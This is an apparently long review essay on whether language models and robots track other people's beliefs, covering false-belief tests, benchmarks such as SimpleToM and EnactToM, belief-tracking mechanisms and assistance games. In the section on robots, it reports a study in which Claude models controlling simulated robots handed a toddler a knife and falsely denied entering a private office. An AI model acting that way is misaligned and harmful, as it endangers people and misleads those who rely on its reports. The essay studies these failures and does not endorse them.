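GPT-3.5 did better with the transparent bag when the question was less direct. It completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" 58 per cent of the time. Ullman at first reported the opposite result because an accidental extra space in the story made "chocolate" the more likely answer.

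Ullman also altered a version of the Sally-Anne test in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99 per cent, although Mark had moved the cat himself. The story ends by stating that neither man knows what happened while he was away, which may have contributed to this mistake.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, too few to show how common the failures are, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it does not understand transparency.

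Kosinski also made the test much harder. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each task has a false-belief story and three similar stories in which the character is not mistaken, for example because she has looked inside the bag. Each of the four also has a reversed version, with the contents and the label swapped. A model solves the task only if it answers all 16 questions about these eight stories correctly. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 per cent to 60 when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20 when he added the ones without a false belief. GPT-4's fell from 95 per cent to 75. Kosinski compares that final score with the performance of six-year-olds, although researchers seldom mark children so strictly. These results support Ullman's doubts about GPT-3.5, but they also show that GPT-4 usually took account of what the character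 had seen or heard.

### People fail some of the altered stories too

Ullman assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in a larger comparison, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did badly on the altered stories, as Ullman had found. The 757 people tested did significantly better than the models but still failed half of the stories.

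The main comparison used five kinds of test. On ordinary false-belief stories, people and models, including Meta's open model Llama 2, got nearly everything right. GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories about behaviour such as misdirection. It did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know something. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her that they are horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it could not tell from the story. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it could evidently make the inference but did not commit to it when asked directly.

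Llama 2 did better than people on the faux pas test, but further tests suggested that it was biased towards saying that people don't know things. In the original test, "no" was always the right answer to the question about what the speaker knew.

Some failures on Ullman's stories may likewise have little to do with beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) tested this by adding sentences that state inferences people normally make themselves, such as that someone who looks at a transparent bag will recognise what is in it. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), many of the errors come from gaps in a model's knowledge of the physical world, since a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. This does not explain failures on the story in which Sam writes the label herself, because a model only needs to know that people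 remember what they have just done to get that story right.

### Which failures have disappeared?

At least one later model has passed the transparent-bag story. In an informal test described in *A T-o-M test*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered "popcorn", while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 still answered "chocolate". But Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, and newer models may have trained on them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call this problem "training away", meaning that a company can correct a model's published failures one at a time without changing how the model reasons about people. They recommend testing open models, which stay the same after release.

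Models' progress on nested beliefs is harder to explain as memorisation of stories. A question about what Ana thinks her flatmate believes is second-order, and each further person's view adds another level. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by He and colleagues in which models got worse with each level. In 2024, Street and colleagues found that models had reached adult level on higher-order questions and GPT-4 was better than adults at the sixth order. People find it hard to keep so many levels in mind, so a model can outperform them partly by keeping better track of a long sentence.

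Models have also improved at working out what a character knows when the story never mentions seeing, noticing or believing. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with stories such as one in which Mary takes a can of Pringles containing mouldy crisps to the supermarket checkout. To answer whether Mary knows about the mould, a model has to infer that nobody can see into a sealed can. GPT-3.5 answered 36.5 per cent of these questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and several others scored over 95 per cent.

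Models still make mistakes when beliefs change. Early models did poorly at tracking who knew what in conversations that people joined and left. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 84.4 per cent on Wang and Tong's questions about changing mental states, and GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored lower. The comparison included no people, so it does not show how far the models are from human performance.

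*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at when someone should change their mind. In one story, Noor believes her cappuccino is made with oat milk. She should change her mind if she tastes almond in the foam, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, because the carton might be for another drink. The test describes 2,415 such clues in text, covering sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and the sense of one's own body.

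| | Best model | Three graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Should the person change her mind? | 86.1% | 94.3% |
| What does she believe afterwards? | 75.4% | 93.8% |
| Should she change her mind, with a distracting clue added? | 80.5% | 90.8% |
| What does she believe afterwards, with a distracting clue added? | 71.3% | 90.0% |

Chan and colleagues found that models too often treated a striking clue as sufficient evidence. Some of this may be a disagreement about how much evidence justifies a new belief, which the researchers had to decide. By Bayes' rule, a carton of almond milk on the counter does make almond milk more likely. Most of the models tested were open-weight, and none was among the most capable closed models of late 2026.

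### Answering and acting

A robot in Ana's kitchen will rarely be asked what she believes, but it has to take her beliefs into account when it acts. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is correctly answering questions about what another agent believes or wants, and it includes predicting what the agent will do. Functional theory of mind is acting well because of what the agent believes or wants, without being asked about it.

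They argue that psychologists usually need to test only the literal kind in people, because people who know what someone is about to do normally take it into account. Language models may not do this, so answering questions well doesn't guarantee that they will behave sensibly.

Their simplest demonstration is a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move in all 100 rounds. A win earns one point, a tie nothing, and a loss costs one point. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between what the best possible player would have earned and what the model did earn:

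Regret = Σ (r\*ₜ – rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r\*ₜ is the reward for the best move. Someone who always plays paper against rock has no regret, and someone who chooses at random scores an average of one point less per round than the best player.

Llama 2's largest chat model correctly predicted 92 per cent of its opponent's moves. If it had always played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.12 points per round. Its actual regret was 0.86, only slightly lower than that of random play. Mixtral, the best of the language models in this first experiment, predicted 97 per cent of moves and still had a regret of 0.54. A simple program that counted the opponent's moves and learned from its rewards had a regret of 0.08.

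This result shows clearly that a model can make a good prediction and fail to use it. It shows much less about whether models attribute beliefs, because a player can notice that an opponent always plays rock without thinking about the opponent's mind. The researchers also asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, so the models could not see their predictions when they chose a move.

### Mouldy crisps

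*SimpleToM* tests how far a model uses its judgement of what someone knows to answer further questions. After asking whether Mary knows about the mould, the researchers ask whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. They then tell the model that Mary paid, and ask whether that was reasonable. Each of the 1,147 stories has three such questions, each with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

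| Model | Does Mary know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

These models did worse than guessing on the second and third questions, so their errors were systematic. GPT-4o-mini usually answered that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but also that she would report it. It made the same mistake as the robot that expects Ana to go to the drying rack, because it predicted what Mary would do if she knew what the reader knows.

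Larger models had the same problem. Gu and colleagues report that several of the strongest models, including GPT-5, scored at least 30 per cent lower on the second question than on the first. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, did better than most and got 84.1 per cent of the second questions right.

The models must have had some ability to connect awareness with action, since GPT-4 could already predict that John would look for his cat in the wrong place. But the plot of that story is about who was in the room, whereas nothing in Mary's story draws attention to what she can see, and the mould is the most striking detail. Mary's story is also still a question-and-answer test. It falls between literal and functional theory of mind because the model has to apply information about Mary but doesn't have to act itself.

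### Games against thinking opponents

Newer experiments use opponents that adapt. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who chose in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose at the same time whether to inspect. The employer was a program that accounted for how its choices would affect the employee's expectations, so players did better by reasoning about what it predicted they would do.

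In one version, the model chose a move. In the other, it first predicted the employer's choice, and its move was the best reply to that prediction. The table shows the average payoff per round.

| Model | Chooses directly | Predicts first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, did about as well as the 67 people. The others earned significantly less. GPT-4.1 may have improved because, like Llama 2, it could anticipate its opponent but did not normally use that ability. Gemini's improvement needs another explanation, because its predictions were worse than chance. It may have improved because predicting first made it change its move more often, since the groups that switched more also tended to earn more. A high score in such a game therefore does not always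 show that the player understood its opponent.

In a second game, a version of rock, paper, scissors, the opponents reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than the 184 people who played. The comparison favours GPT-5, because the people had only three seconds for each move while GPT-5 could reason at length. Even so, GPT-5 played much better than Llama 2 did against an opponent that never changed its move.

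These opponents were still programs playing to win. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation. Two players each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. For example, a chef and a fisherman might receive the words "oven", "net", "salmon" and "time".

- If both know each other's profession, the obvious choice is "salmon", which has something to do with both.
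- If the chef knows that the other player is a fisherman, but the fisherman knows nothing about the chef, both should choose "net". The fisherman has no way of knowing that "salmon" suits them both.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and choose "time", a common word with no connection to either.

Both players always learn from the rules who knows what. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. The other 13 models ranged from very small open ones to Google's lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and most of them succeeded only about 20 to 30 per cent of the time in the second situation. The failures usually came from the player who knew more, which chose as if its partner knew just as much. When neither player knew anything about the other, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless it was instructed to think about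 what the other player knew.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the word lists, which may have helped it find the intended choices. But the other models' errors are consistent with those in *SimpleToM*. Models often fail to set aside information they have, even when the text makes it plain that the other person lacks it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in simulated homes, where seven leading models answered an average of 45 per cent of belief questions correctly on the hardest tasks but completed none of those tasks reliably.

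### How models keep track of beliefs

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a particular piece of information from those numbers. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, who found that the activity differed according to whether a character's belief was true or false. This correlational evidence shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it to answer, and a probe might be detecting wording that tends to go with false beliefs.

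To find out what information a model uses to answer a question, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether the answer changes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on an open Llama 3 model. The researchers gave the model short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They then copied some of the model's internal activity from processing one story into its processing of another, and checked whether the answer changed as they had predicted.

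They found that the model gives each character, object and drink an internal label based on the order in which it appears, and stores related labels together. To answer a question about what a character believes is in a container, the model uses the labels for the character and the container to find the drink's label, then uses that label to look up the drink itself. If the story specifies that one character can see the other, the model adds a marker. It uses the marker to retrieve what the other character did and adds that to what the first one believes.

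This is good causal evidence that the model does more than match the story to a familiar one, at least in stories this simple. The mechanism resembles the robot's list of where each person last saw each object. The experiment does not show that the model can represent mistakes that such a list leaves out, such as Ana's mistake about the identical mug.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes that models use the same internal slot for what a character believes and what is actually true, but send different information there for each. It also proposes that beliefs about beliefs use this slot. If so, this might help explain why models so often answer with the real state of affairs when they should answer with the character's belief, although a shared slot does not make such mistakes inevitable.

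It is less clear whether any of this machinery is specific to reasoning about minds, since following any story involves keeping track of who has what. Kosinski found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on two kinds of false-belief task, one with mislabelled containers and the other with moved objects, and took this as a sign that both depend on one ability, such as detecting false beliefs. But that ability could also be general skill with language, since the models ranged from the tiny GPT-1 to GPT-4, and the larger ones are better at almost everything.

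### Is matching people's answers enough?

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from two different ideas of what it means to have a theory of mind. One is that a model explains an action by attributing the same mental state that people would. The other is that it infers the mental state from the action by the same kind of computation that people use. Most of the positive results concern the first idea, while tests like Ullman's are meant to assess the second. A model can therefore match people on the standard stories without reasoning as they do.

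They favour the second criterion. A table of memorised products gives the right answer to every multiplication it contains, but it does not multiply. An engineer could make a robot pass the mirror test, in which an animal touches a mark on its own face after seeing its reflection, by programming it to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for animals. Ullman applies the same reasoning to the false-belief task, which can be a sound test for children even if a machine passes it in some uninteresting way.

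Riemer and colleagues disagree. They define an ability by the problem it solves, and think it makes no practical difference whether a system has an explicit model of other minds if it adapts well to other agents. Kosinski also doubts that the distinction matters in practice, and argues that if each neuron in a person's brain were replaced with a device that did exactly the same job, the result should still count as understanding other people, although none of the devices would. Kosinski concludes that a network can have abilities its parts lack, so being made of simple units is no reason to deny a language model a theory of mind. That seems right, but it does not show that current models have one, because nobody built them as copies of a brain.

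The demand for the *same* computation is also hard to apply, because psychologists do not agree on how people attribute mental states. People might use something like inverse planning, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a judgement. Until that is settled, nobody can say for certain whether a model does what people do. Harder tests do not solve the problem, because they tend to require more memory and world knowledge as well as more understanding of people.

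For most purposes, it would be enough to require only that the computation give the right answer in situations new to the model, whether or not people compute it the same way. Hu and colleagues point to the AGENT benchmark as a step in this direction. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend the approach researchers developed for animals and young children, ruling out simpler explanations one by one, including learned associations, and building a case from several kinds of evidence. By that standard, the evidence is fairly strong that the best models keep track of who knows what in short written stories, but much weaker that they use this information whenever it matters.

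## Does the ability survive when a model has to see and act in a physical setting?

At present the ability survives only in part. Models that do well on written stories do much worse when they have to watch a scene, divide work in a simulated home or control a robot. But many of these failures may have little to do with understanding people. A model can also misjudge where things are, react too slowly or waste its messages, and a low score doesn't show the cause.

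### What a physical setting adds

A model reading a story is told that Ana was out when her flatmate moved the mug, but a robot in the kitchen has to work out from its own cameras what Ana could see, remember what she missed, and act in time to be useful.

Psychologists call the first of these skills visual perspective-taking. John Flavell, who studied it in children, distinguished two levels. Level 1 is working out whether someone can see an object, for example whether the open fridge door hides the drying rack from Ana. Level 2 is working out how things look from another person's position. If Ana is facing the robot, a mug on the robot's left is on her right.

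Both levels depend on geometry, which vision-language models handle surprisingly poorly. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Trafton, 2025) tested them on pictures of objects arranged on a table, with questions as simple as whether one object is to the left of another. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could lower their scores. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had language models control real and simulated robots. The newest models could sometimes walk a four-legged robot through a maze, but models still failed at tasks that required remembering a layout or tracking the robot's own position. A model that can't track the robot's position can't work out what Ana can see, even if it can reason that people know only what they have seen.

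A model can also have all the information it needs and still ignore the other person's view. In the perspective test described earlier, vision-language models usually answered from their own viewpoint, but several did much better when they reasoned first, so misreading the image can't explain all their errors. Adults sometimes make this mistake too. In a 2003 experiment by Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr, participants hid an object in a bag and then followed instructions from someone who didn't know what was in the bag. When an instruction described the hidden object better than the intended one, participants often took the speaker to mean the hidden object.

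The models Berman's team tested were also too slow to control a legged robot's joints in real time. That takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could manage only one every two and a half to five seconds, so the team paused the simulator between decisions. A separate, faster controller can handle balance, and language models do much better when they only have to direct that controller. But in five seconds Ana could reach the cupboard and find that her mug is gone, and the model would then be acting on an outdated idea of what she believes.

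Roboticists became interested in theory of mind long before language models could control robots. In 2002, Brian Scassellati proposed basing a humanoid robot's social abilities on psychologists' theories of how children develop theirs. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) says his paper is generally considered the first systematic attempt of this kind. The paper was mostly a plan, and the parts Scassellati had begun to build covered basic skills such as finding faces and eyes and distinguishing living things from objects.

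### Watching someone at home

One way to add vision is to replace the story with a video. MMToM-QA uses 134 videos of a simulated person moving around a home, with some of the information given in text. The model answers multiple-choice questions about what the person believes and what she is trying to do. AutoToM raised GPT-4o's score on this test from 44.0 to 75.5 per cent.

In MMToM-QA, the model only has to interpret the person. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether it can decide what a robot should do to help. Its 590 scenarios are set in two home simulators and cover two kinds of task. In false-belief correction, the robot should notice that someone is wrong about where an object is and correct the mistake. In the other task, the robot has to infer an unstated goal from clues such as repeated failed attempts, then help achieve it. Some characters are children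 or use wheelchairs, so the robot may also need to notice what they can't reach.

The videos include the moment when the mistake becomes visible. Alice comes back, for example, and walks around looking for an object that has moved. The model then works through six steps:

1. what is happening
2. what the robot believes, and what it thinks the person believes
3. what the robot should want to achieve
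4. what it intends to do
5. its decision
6. a list of actions, such as opening the fridge and picking up the milk.

Nine trained people did better than all the models. GPT-4o, one of the two best existing models, improved when it followed the six steps, but it still failed almost every time. It scored 2.91 per cent for its action lists with the steps, 0.82 per cent when it went straight to the decision and actions, and 0.90 per cent when it reasoned in its usual way.

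The team also trained its own model, which beat GPT-4o by about 12 points on both decisions and actions. This would put its action score at roughly 15 per cent. Unlike GPT-4o, the model was trained on four-fifths of the scenarios and rewarded for matching steps written by human annotators, so part of its lead may come from learning how the annotators describe a plan.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Models often described clothing or the room but left out the direction of people's movements and the order of events, which reveal what someone has missed. In one kitchen scene, a model might predict that a person is cleaning kitchenware when she is actually looking for something that someone else has taken. The model could have failed to perceive her searching, or it could have perceived the search but failed to understand her and guessed a common kitchen activity instead.

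MindPower also doesn't require the model to carry out its plan and deal with the consequences. Liu and colleagues say the lack of live, interactive tests is a general weakness of this research, because a robot has to reason about people while interacting with them.

### A home in which nobody knows everything

EnactToM, which Juneja and colleagues published in May 2026, requires models to act on what others know as well as answer questions about it. Each task puts two to four agents, controlled by language models, in a simulated home. Each agent has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs in. This information includes facts but no plan, so the agents have to decide whom to tell and when. Some agents can't enter certain rooms, messages are limited, and in 57 per cent of tasks some agents can't contact each other directly. All 300 tasks have a shared goal, and half also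 give agents private goals.

The models use high-level commands, such as finding a named object or opening a fridge, so the tasks require little skill in seeing or moving. The main difficulty should be keeping track of what everyone knows.

The researchers express this with an operator K, for knowledge. If φ is the fact that a bowl is on the table, then

K(Ana, φ)

means that Ana knows the bowl is on the table. This is true if she has seen it there or someone has told her. The operator can also apply to knowledge itself:

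K(robot, K(Ana, φ))

This means the robot knows that Ana knows. The tasks go up to three levels. K does not represent false beliefs, so K(Ana, φ) is false both when Ana wrongly thinks the bowl is in the sink and when she has no idea where it is.

Before a task enters the benchmark, a planning program checks that it has a solution. The program treats seeing something and sending a message as actions that change what an agent knows, and each message counts toward the sender's limit. Suppose the robot has to know that Ana knows where the bowl is, and Ana can send two messages. In the program's solution, Ana puts the bowl on the table, sees it there, tells the robot where it is, and then adds that she knows this. In real life the first message would be enough, since people usually know what they have just reported.

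A further check is meant to remove tasks that are difficult for physical reasons. Agents first attempt each task with all private information shared among them. If they fail, the task is rejected. Without this check, 51 per cent of the tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information.

Each model attempted each task three times. An attempt succeeded if every object ended up in the required state. Afterwards, the agents answered questions about what the others knew, such as what state another agent thought the fridge was in. Task success measures functional theory of mind, and the answers measure literal theory of mind. The table gives percentages for the standard and hard sets of tasks.

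| Model | Standard: attempts that succeeded | Standard: tasks completed all three times | Standard: belief questions | Hard: attempts that succeeded | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 0 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
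| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 0 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

No model completed any hard task in all three attempts, but on average the models correctly answered 45 per cent of the belief questions about those tasks.

This gap doesn't appear on the standard tasks. Both Gemini models did considerably better at the tasks than at the belief questions, and across all seven models the average success rate and the average score on belief questions are almost equal, at about 19 per cent. On the hard tasks, the success rate fell to 5 per cent while the score on belief questions more than doubled. Since the models were the same, the questions that came with the hard tasks must have been easier for them.

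The way the researchers made the hard tasks probably contributed to this. A program generated new tasks from examples of old ones, and 90 per cent of those examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3.2 had failed, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. Choosing examples because models failed to act well, without also choosing ones with difficult questions, will tend to widen the gap between acting and answering. The hard set is useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often models would fail in an ordinary home.

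The zeros for reproducible success are also less striking than they sound. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of attempts would succeed three times in a row on only about one in 3,000 tasks. The percentages for tasks completed all three times are all multiples of 2.5, and the reported margins of error fit 120 attempts, so each set probably had about 40 tasks rather than the 150 that the paper describes. With 40 tasks, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 also had missing attempts, which the researchers counted as failures.

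### How the agents failed

The researchers examined 40 failed attempts by hand and attributed 37 of them to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven, an agent shared a crucial fact too late. In one of these, three agents had to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet, and only the first agent knew which one. It spent 15 turns on other jobs while the second agent guessed the wrong cabinet and sent the third there with the frame. The first agent sent the correct answer on turn 16, when the attempt was nearly over.

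In four other cases, agents wasted messages. One agent knew which table a glass belonged on but could contact only one partner. It tried to tell a different agent and got an error naming the partner it could reach. It then messaged that partner about a chest of drawers and never mentioned the table. Other agents repeatedly asked a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter.

In eight cases, an agent did something useful but never told the teammate who needed to know. For example, one agent opened a fridge as required and didn't mention it. This is a failure to communicate, but it can't have caused the task to fail by itself, because only the physical result counts. The team in the fridge example was still looking for a bottle near the end.

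Some behaviour that Juneja and colleagues count as failure looks reasonable. In one task, the shared goal was to leave the fridge open, but one agent had a private goal to have it closed and announced the conflict in its first message. The researchers object that this lets the others block its private goal, but people sharing a home with a robot might well prefer it to tell them about such conflicts.

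It is harder to tell how many of the other failures came from misunderstanding a partner. Revealing everyone's information removes the need to imagine what others don't know, but it also removes most of the need to plan messages. An agent might correctly represent that its partner doesn't know the right cabinet and still put off telling it because it judges urgency poorly. To separate these explanations, researchers could interrupt an attempt and ask the agent what its partner knows. If the first agent in the picture-frame task answered correctly on turn 4, its problem would be setting priorities. EnactToM places its questions only at the end, when an agent may have learned things it didn't know when it had to act.

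### The same situation in text and with a robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares written scenarios with robot control more directly. It covers the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved helpfully, honestly and harmlessly when a situation was only a written hypothetical, but often did not when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation.

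Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these figures are not estimates of how often robots would do such things in real homes. But they show that good behaviour in text doesn't guarantee good behaviour with a robot. This is becoming a practical concern because, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out, one general-purpose model, Astra, has already beaten specialised robot-control systems at handling objects.

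The two failures probably have different causes. Haiku probably knew that knives are dangerous for toddlers, since the models rarely went wrong in the written versions. It may have brought the knife because it failed to recognise the knife or the child, or lost track of what the robot was holding. The researchers' general explanation is that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. Researchers could check this by giving Haiku an accurate written description of the scene while it controls the robot. If it then stopped delivering knives, perception was probably the problem.

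Poor perception can't explain the false denials in the same way, because Fable at least suspected that it had entered the office. The denials also don't suggest that it misjudged what anyone else knew. They are failures of honesty, which a theory-of-mind test would not detect.

So neither result is good evidence that Claude understands people less well when it controls a robot. A proper test would require the robot to see everything correctly and still have to account for someone else's mistaken belief. For instance, it might see Ana's mug on the rack, remember that she was out when someone moved it, and have to decide whether to tell her.

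### Does a robot need to infer what people think?

Jung argues that robotics relies too heavily on inferring hidden mental states. In his example, two people pass in a hallway, and one raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the usual account, the other sees the movement, infers an intention to greet, and waves back. Jung thinks this account gets most social life wrong because it assumes that the meaning of an action comes from a mental state behind it, that we understand others by inference, and that a passive observer could in principle find everything needed for understanding in the action and its context.

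Jung draws instead on research into conversation, which treats meaning as something people settle between them as they respond to each other. A raised hand has what he calls "meaning potential", and it becomes a greeting when the other person treats it as one. Likewise, people often say "thank you" because the situation calls for it, whether or not they feel grateful. A robot built on this view would spend less effort working out what people think and more on responding promptly, noticing when its response didn't fit, and correcting it.

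This is a fair criticism of tests such as MMToM-QA, in which the model watches someone it can't question or help. It also explains why a robot might get by with a limited understanding of Ana. If she opens the cupboard and looks puzzled, the robot can point to the rack. If she shakes her head, it can try something else. Jung credits theory of mind with major advances in robotics and doesn't want to abandon it, but he thinks it covers only some of the situations robots will face. He expects progress to stall if roboticists treat it as the foundation for all of them.

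Two of his examples are weaker than they look. He says that language models produce sensible replies by predicting what is plausible, without inferring mental states, but the open Llama model described earlier tracks what each character in a simple story has seen. He also cites 2016 work by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues on self-driving cars that account for how other drivers will react. Those cars did rely on interaction, but they predicted the reactions with a model of what drivers want, learned from examples of human driving.

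The best reply to Jung is that interaction can correct a misunderstanding only after it becomes apparent. Ana's false belief began while she was out, and she may do nothing on her way into the kitchen that reveals it. A robot that remembers what she missed can tell her about the mug before she starts looking. Waiting until she looks puzzled would waste only a few seconds with a mug, but she could burn herself if her flatmate has left a hot pan where she normally puts her hand. In EnactToM's picture-frame task, the agents also had very few messages with which to recover from a wrong guess.

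Inference and interaction can also work together. A robot using inverse planning can treat Ana's response to its own actions as further evidence about what she wants and believes. It could hold out the mug, see her reach past it for a plate, and revise its guess about what she wants. Jung's argument is most persuasive where mistakes are minor and people respond quickly, as in most conversations. The more serious a mistake would be, and the longer it would take to come to light, the more a robot needs to work out in advance what someone doesn't know.

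## Does modelling people's minds make AI better at interpreting and helping them?

Modelling what people want makes AI better at interpreting requests and at helping. There is much less evidence about modelling what people believe, because in most experiments with human partners, everyone could see all the information relevant to the task. In one experiment, a helper that had learned nothing about people worked better with them than one trained on recordings of human play. A system can also use its understanding of people against them.

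### What a request leaves unsaid

Suppose Ana asks a robot to get her mug out of the cupboard, not knowing that her flatmate has moved it to the drying rack. A robot that takes her literally will open the cupboard and report that the mug isn't there. A robot that assumes she knows where everything is will look for another interpretation, perhaps that some other mug in the cupboard is hers. But a robot that knows she missed the move can work out that she wants the mug and mentioned the cupboard only because she thinks it is there, so it will go to the rack.

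People leave things out of their requests even when nobody is mistaken. "Can you hold that door?" is usually clear because the listener can see where the speaker is going. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extended inverse planning to requests like this. Its system, CLIPS, infers what a person wants from her words and actions together. DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme helped to fund it.

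CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal and works out a plan for both herself and her helper. She follows her own part of the plan with noisy rationality, and sometimes mentions a few of its steps aloud. The helper then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(g, π | a, u) ∝ P(g, π) × P(a | π) × P(u | π)

Here g is her goal, π is the joint plan, a is what she did and u is what she said. A planner supplies P(a | π), as in ordinary inverse planning. A language model supplies P(u | π) by estimating how likely someone is to describe the planned steps in those words. The helper then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals and plans that are still plausible. It does not count its own past behaviour as evidence, because it might then infer from its own inactivity that the person wants something she can get without help.

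In one puzzle, a player in a maze of locked doors is trying to reach one of four coloured gems and asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" There are three red keys. A literal helper might pick up any of them, but CLIPS infers from her route and request that she wants the yellow gem, and picks up the red key she needs to reach it. In another puzzle, she asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both.

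The team tested CLIPS on 30 such puzzles and had 100 people judge 15 of them each.

| Helper | Probability given to the true goal | Share of its chosen help that was right | Steps to reach the goal, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Inverse planning from words only | 0.55 | 90% | 1.26 |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 1.68 |
| Literal helper that takes the easiest reading | – | 65% | 1.55 |
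| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – |

The literal helper and the words-only planner both use a language model to interpret the same request. The planner also models what goal and plan could lie behind the request, and it chose the right help far more often, so modelling the speaker's goal clearly improved interpretation here. Across 25 household problems, CLIPS again did best, for example when someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", meaning three of each.

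The researchers designed these problems around ambiguity, and a simulated partner carried out the plans, so the advantage may be smaller for everyday requests to a real robot. GPT-4V is also several generations old. More importantly, CLIPS, like Zhi-Xuan's earlier method, does not infer false beliefs, so it could not explain why Ana asks for a mug from a cupboard that doesn't contain it.

### Helping as a game with a hidden goal

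A helper often has to act before anyone asks for anything. An assistance game is a model of cooperation in which a machine helps a person whose goal it must infer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot with these parts:

- a set of situations, and a rule that gives the probability of each next situation after both players act
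- a set of actions for each player
- a set of possible goals, written θ (theta), where only the human knows the true one
- a reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the situation s, the human's action, the robot's action and the true goal, and which both players receive
- starting probabilities for the situation and the goal, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Because both players receive the same reward, the robot benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from teaching it. The robot aims to satisfy her desires rather than adopt them, so if she wants coffee, it aims for her to have coffee and doesn't want any itself.

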